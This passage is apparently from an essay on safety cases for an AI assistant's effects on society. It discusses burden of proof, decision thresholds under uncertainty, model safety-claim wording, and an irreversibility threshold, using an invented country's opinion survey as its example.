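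The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Suppose its developer published the reasons for its default answers, accepted appeals to an independent body, and had it offer an opposing argument on request. If the extra cost were small, the assistant would be at least as good as it is now by all six standards, and better by several. People can therefore recommend these changes without agreeing on a standard. It is harder to judge whether the country would be better off with no assistant at all, because the standards may then conflict. Someone who judges by welfare would count the lost help with caring for a parent as a harm, while someone who judges by diversity may welcome the assistant's removal.

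Such rankings get rarer as standards are added. If six standards were independent and each was equally likely to favour either of two options, all six would agree only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Real standards overlap, so they agree more often. The philosopher A. John Simmons notes that a series of improvements can lead away from the best outcome, as climbing the nearest hill can take a walker away from the highest mountain. For example, a fairer assistant might attract the remaining non-users and leave one company with even more influence.

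People often agree about a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, some because it is useful to humans and others for its own sake. Likewise, people who judge by welfare, by rights or by fair procedure would all condemn an assistant that told one religious minority the wrong date for an election. A safety case can include each group's argument for the same limit on the assistant.

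Agreement of this kind gives little guidance on the next case, because people haven't settled which reason counts. It can also be mistaken, for example if most people have asked the same assistant what is acceptable.

### Who has to prove what

Critics who say that an assistant has damaged public debate need a baseline as much as developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists systemic risks from widespread deployment as one of three categories of AI risk, alongside misuse and malfunction, but it warns that a listed risk isn't necessarily likely or severe. Critics therefore can't cite the list as evidence that a particular chatbot has done harm. If neither side can prove its case, the result depends on which side had the burden of proof.

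There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, who created the risk, profits from it, and can run experiments before release. British regulators already do this in several industries, setting goals and requiring operators to show how they meet them. Habli and colleagues trace the approach to the nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and say it spread after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988.

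Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use aircraft to explain what the developer should have to show. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They object that current safety cases for advanced AI tend to call a system safe because the developer couldn't find a problem at release. That argument would be especially weak for effects on society, because a developer could fail to find a problem simply by not surveying anyone.

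A developer can't prove that a product will never harm a society, and a rule requiring such proof would have blocked the printing press. The rule would also protect whatever people already use, including social media, which Dan Williams thinks chatbots improve on. A government could use the rule to keep out an assistant whose answers it disliked.

Putting the burden of proof on critics would stop people from blocking a product with a vague allegation. But critics can't see the usage records, and a loss of variety may have no victim who would gather evidence. By the time critics had proof, the change might be hard to undo.

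A public body could measure changes across the country. No single developer can separate its own effects from its rivals' by studying its own customers, and a national survey serves everyone. The objection is that taxpayers would pay to check a private product, but a levy on developers could cover the cost.

Dividing the burden of proof seems more reasonable than placing all of it on one party. The critic would have to name a baseline, a standard and a plausible way for the assistant to cause the harm. The developer would then have to produce evidence about that mechanism, and the public body would measure the population.

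Somebody still has to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete, and the right choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose people judge that releasing a harmful assistant would be nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one. If *p* is the chance that the assistant is harmful, the expected loss is 9*p* for releasing it and 1 − *p* for withholding it, so releasing it is better only if *p* is below 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the limit would be 50%. How much worse one mistake is than the other is a value judgement, so the developer shouldn't make it alone.

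### Claims that remain possible

A developer that can't claim "acceptably safe for society" can still honestly make several other claims. The table gives example wording for each, using invented limits, and a sign that the claim has failed.

| Type of claim | Model wording | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on a named baseline | "If the day of adoption is the right comparison and a fall of 7 points is tolerable, the change in the spread of opinion is acceptable." | The fall exceeds 7 points, or the developer picks another date after seeing the results |
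| True on every candidate baseline | "The assistant makes fewer errors about how to vote than a search engine, a newspaper guide or its own previous version." | It does worse than one of the three, or a critic names a reasonable comparison that the developer left out |
| Reversibility preserved | "If the country withdraws the assistant, schools and offices can return to their earlier methods within 30 days." | In a trial week without it, staff can't do the work |
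| Monitored, with a trigger | "An independent body repeats the survey every year. If the spread falls by 2 more points, the assistant will show opposing arguments by default within 30 days." | The survey is late, or the spread falls by 2 points and nobody acts |
| Limited to a mechanism | "When users ask about a public dispute, at least 95% of answers present two or more serious positions." | An audit finds a lower share, or real conversations differ from the audited ones |
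| No claim | "The developer makes no claim about the assistant's effect on the range of opinion, because nobody has measured it." | Its advertising calls the assistant safe for society, or it is holding back relevant evidence |

A safety claim that depends on the choice of baseline is easy to abuse, because a developer can search for a baseline on which the claim holds. Publishing results for several baselines makes this harder. A claim that holds on every candidate baseline avoids this problem, but it will usually concern something narrow, such as voting rules, where everybody wants fewer errors.

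Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that people maintain from the start of development until a system's retirement. A claim with monitoring comes closest to that. Such a claim is worth little unless someone can carry out the promised action, so it often depends on preserving reversibility. The change that triggers the action must also be large enough to detect. If 1,000 people answer the survey and their opinions form a roughly bell-shaped curve, chance can move the measured spread by about a point from one year to the next. Chance would therefore often set off a trigger of half a point, but would rarely produce a fall of 2 points.

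A safety claim about a mechanism doesn't need any measurement from before deployment, so it is the most useful option when nobody surveyed the country beforehand. But the harm may come through a different mechanism. For example, an assistant that presents two serious positions in every answer could still narrow opinion if it gives everyone the same two and people used to hold ten.

If a developer reports that nobody has measured an effect, the regulator knows what is missing and can pay for the measurement or refuse permission, whereas an omission may go unnoticed. Developers may fear that admitting a gap will count against them. A regulator could reduce that fear by treating omissions more severely than admitted gaps.

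### An irreversibility threshold

People who can't agree whether a change is good may still agree to keep the option of undoing it. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) uses this idea to propose a threshold called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. Most regulation corrects harm after it happens. Duseja thinks this is inadequate once harm is "effectively irreversible", meaning that nobody can get the affected system working as well as before within a period that matters for governance.

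A harm crosses the threshold if it meets three conditions. Intervention can't restore the system, the harm has altered trust or credibility across many decisions, and it spreads faster than anyone can correct it. Duseja proposes different responses to different harms:

- Ordinary correction for harms that people can repair.
- Strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault, for irreversible harms that stay local, such as a fabricated accusation that ruins one person's reputation.
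- Preventive design for irreversible harms that spread through society. This includes human oversight that others can trace, limits on how uncertain a system may be when it decides, interfaces that slow people down, and records of where content came from.
- Economic policy for job losses caused by AI that works as intended.

The proposal would make regulators ask about recovery before release, which existing rules for AI don't always require. But the threshold is difficult to apply to opinion. Suppose the assistant disappeared from the invented country and the spread, starting at 18, closed a quarter of its remaining gap to 24 each year. It would be within 2 points of 24 after four years and within 1 point after seven. If governments care about the next five years, the change is reversible if recovery means coming within 2 points, but irreversible if it means coming within 1. Both conclusions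 assume that 24 is the level to return to.

The threshold also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from good ones. If an assistant persuaded a country to give up a false belief about vaccines, the change might alter trust, spread quickly and be impossible to undo, yet most people would welcome it. Someone therefore has to decide that a change is harmful before applying the test, which brings back the disagreement that testing for reversibility seemed to avoid.

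A regulator would have to forecast whether a harm will be irreversible, and a harm can build up through a series of releases that each look reversible. Prevention can also hurt people, because those who go without good medical advice for three years can't get those years back. The proposed safeguards may not work on this kind of harm either. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people about biased suggestions didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, though an interface that slowed them down might do better.

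Irreversibility is more useful for deciding how much evidence to demand than for deciding what is harmful. If a mistake would be hard to undo, releasing a harmful assistant might be thirty times as bad as withholding a harmless one, rather than nine times. The developer would then have to show that the chance of harm was below about 3%.

### The strongest claim about the survey

In the invented country, the survey began long before people adopted the assistant, so there is a good record of the past. The standards conflict, and no public body has chosen between them. The strongest statement that the evidence supports would be something like this:

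> In the three years after the country adopted the assistant, the standard deviation of answers to the yearly survey fell from 24 to 18, below the minimum of 20 that the developer set before release. The spread is 9 points below where the earlier trend would have put it, but within the range of the previous ten years, when it rose from 14 to 24. Users' answers now vary less than non-users' (17 against 21.5). The assistant may have caused part of the fall, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Nobody has tested whether the fall has made people's lives worse or made it harder for them to find and voice unpopular views. The developer alone controls the default answers, publishes no reasons and hears no appeals, and users have no rival assistant. By the standards of fair procedure and freedom from domination, that arrangement is unacceptable however much opinions vary.

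The developer would probably like to add that a spread of 18 is safe because the country has lived with it before. It can say only that 18 is an acceptable level if the spread six years before adoption was acceptable. That wouldn't settle whether the way the country returned to it was acceptable too. Critics would probably like to write that the assistant has homogenized the country, but they would first have to show that people converged because of a shared influence and not because of shared reasons.

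Some of the gaps are easy to fill. If the analysts asked a few thousand adults to find and explain an argument against the popular view, they would know within months how many can't do it. To replace "may have caused" with a firmer claim, they would need to know how the same people's opinions changed before and after they started using the assistant. If the old survey kept its respondents' names, the analysts could start by calling them back.
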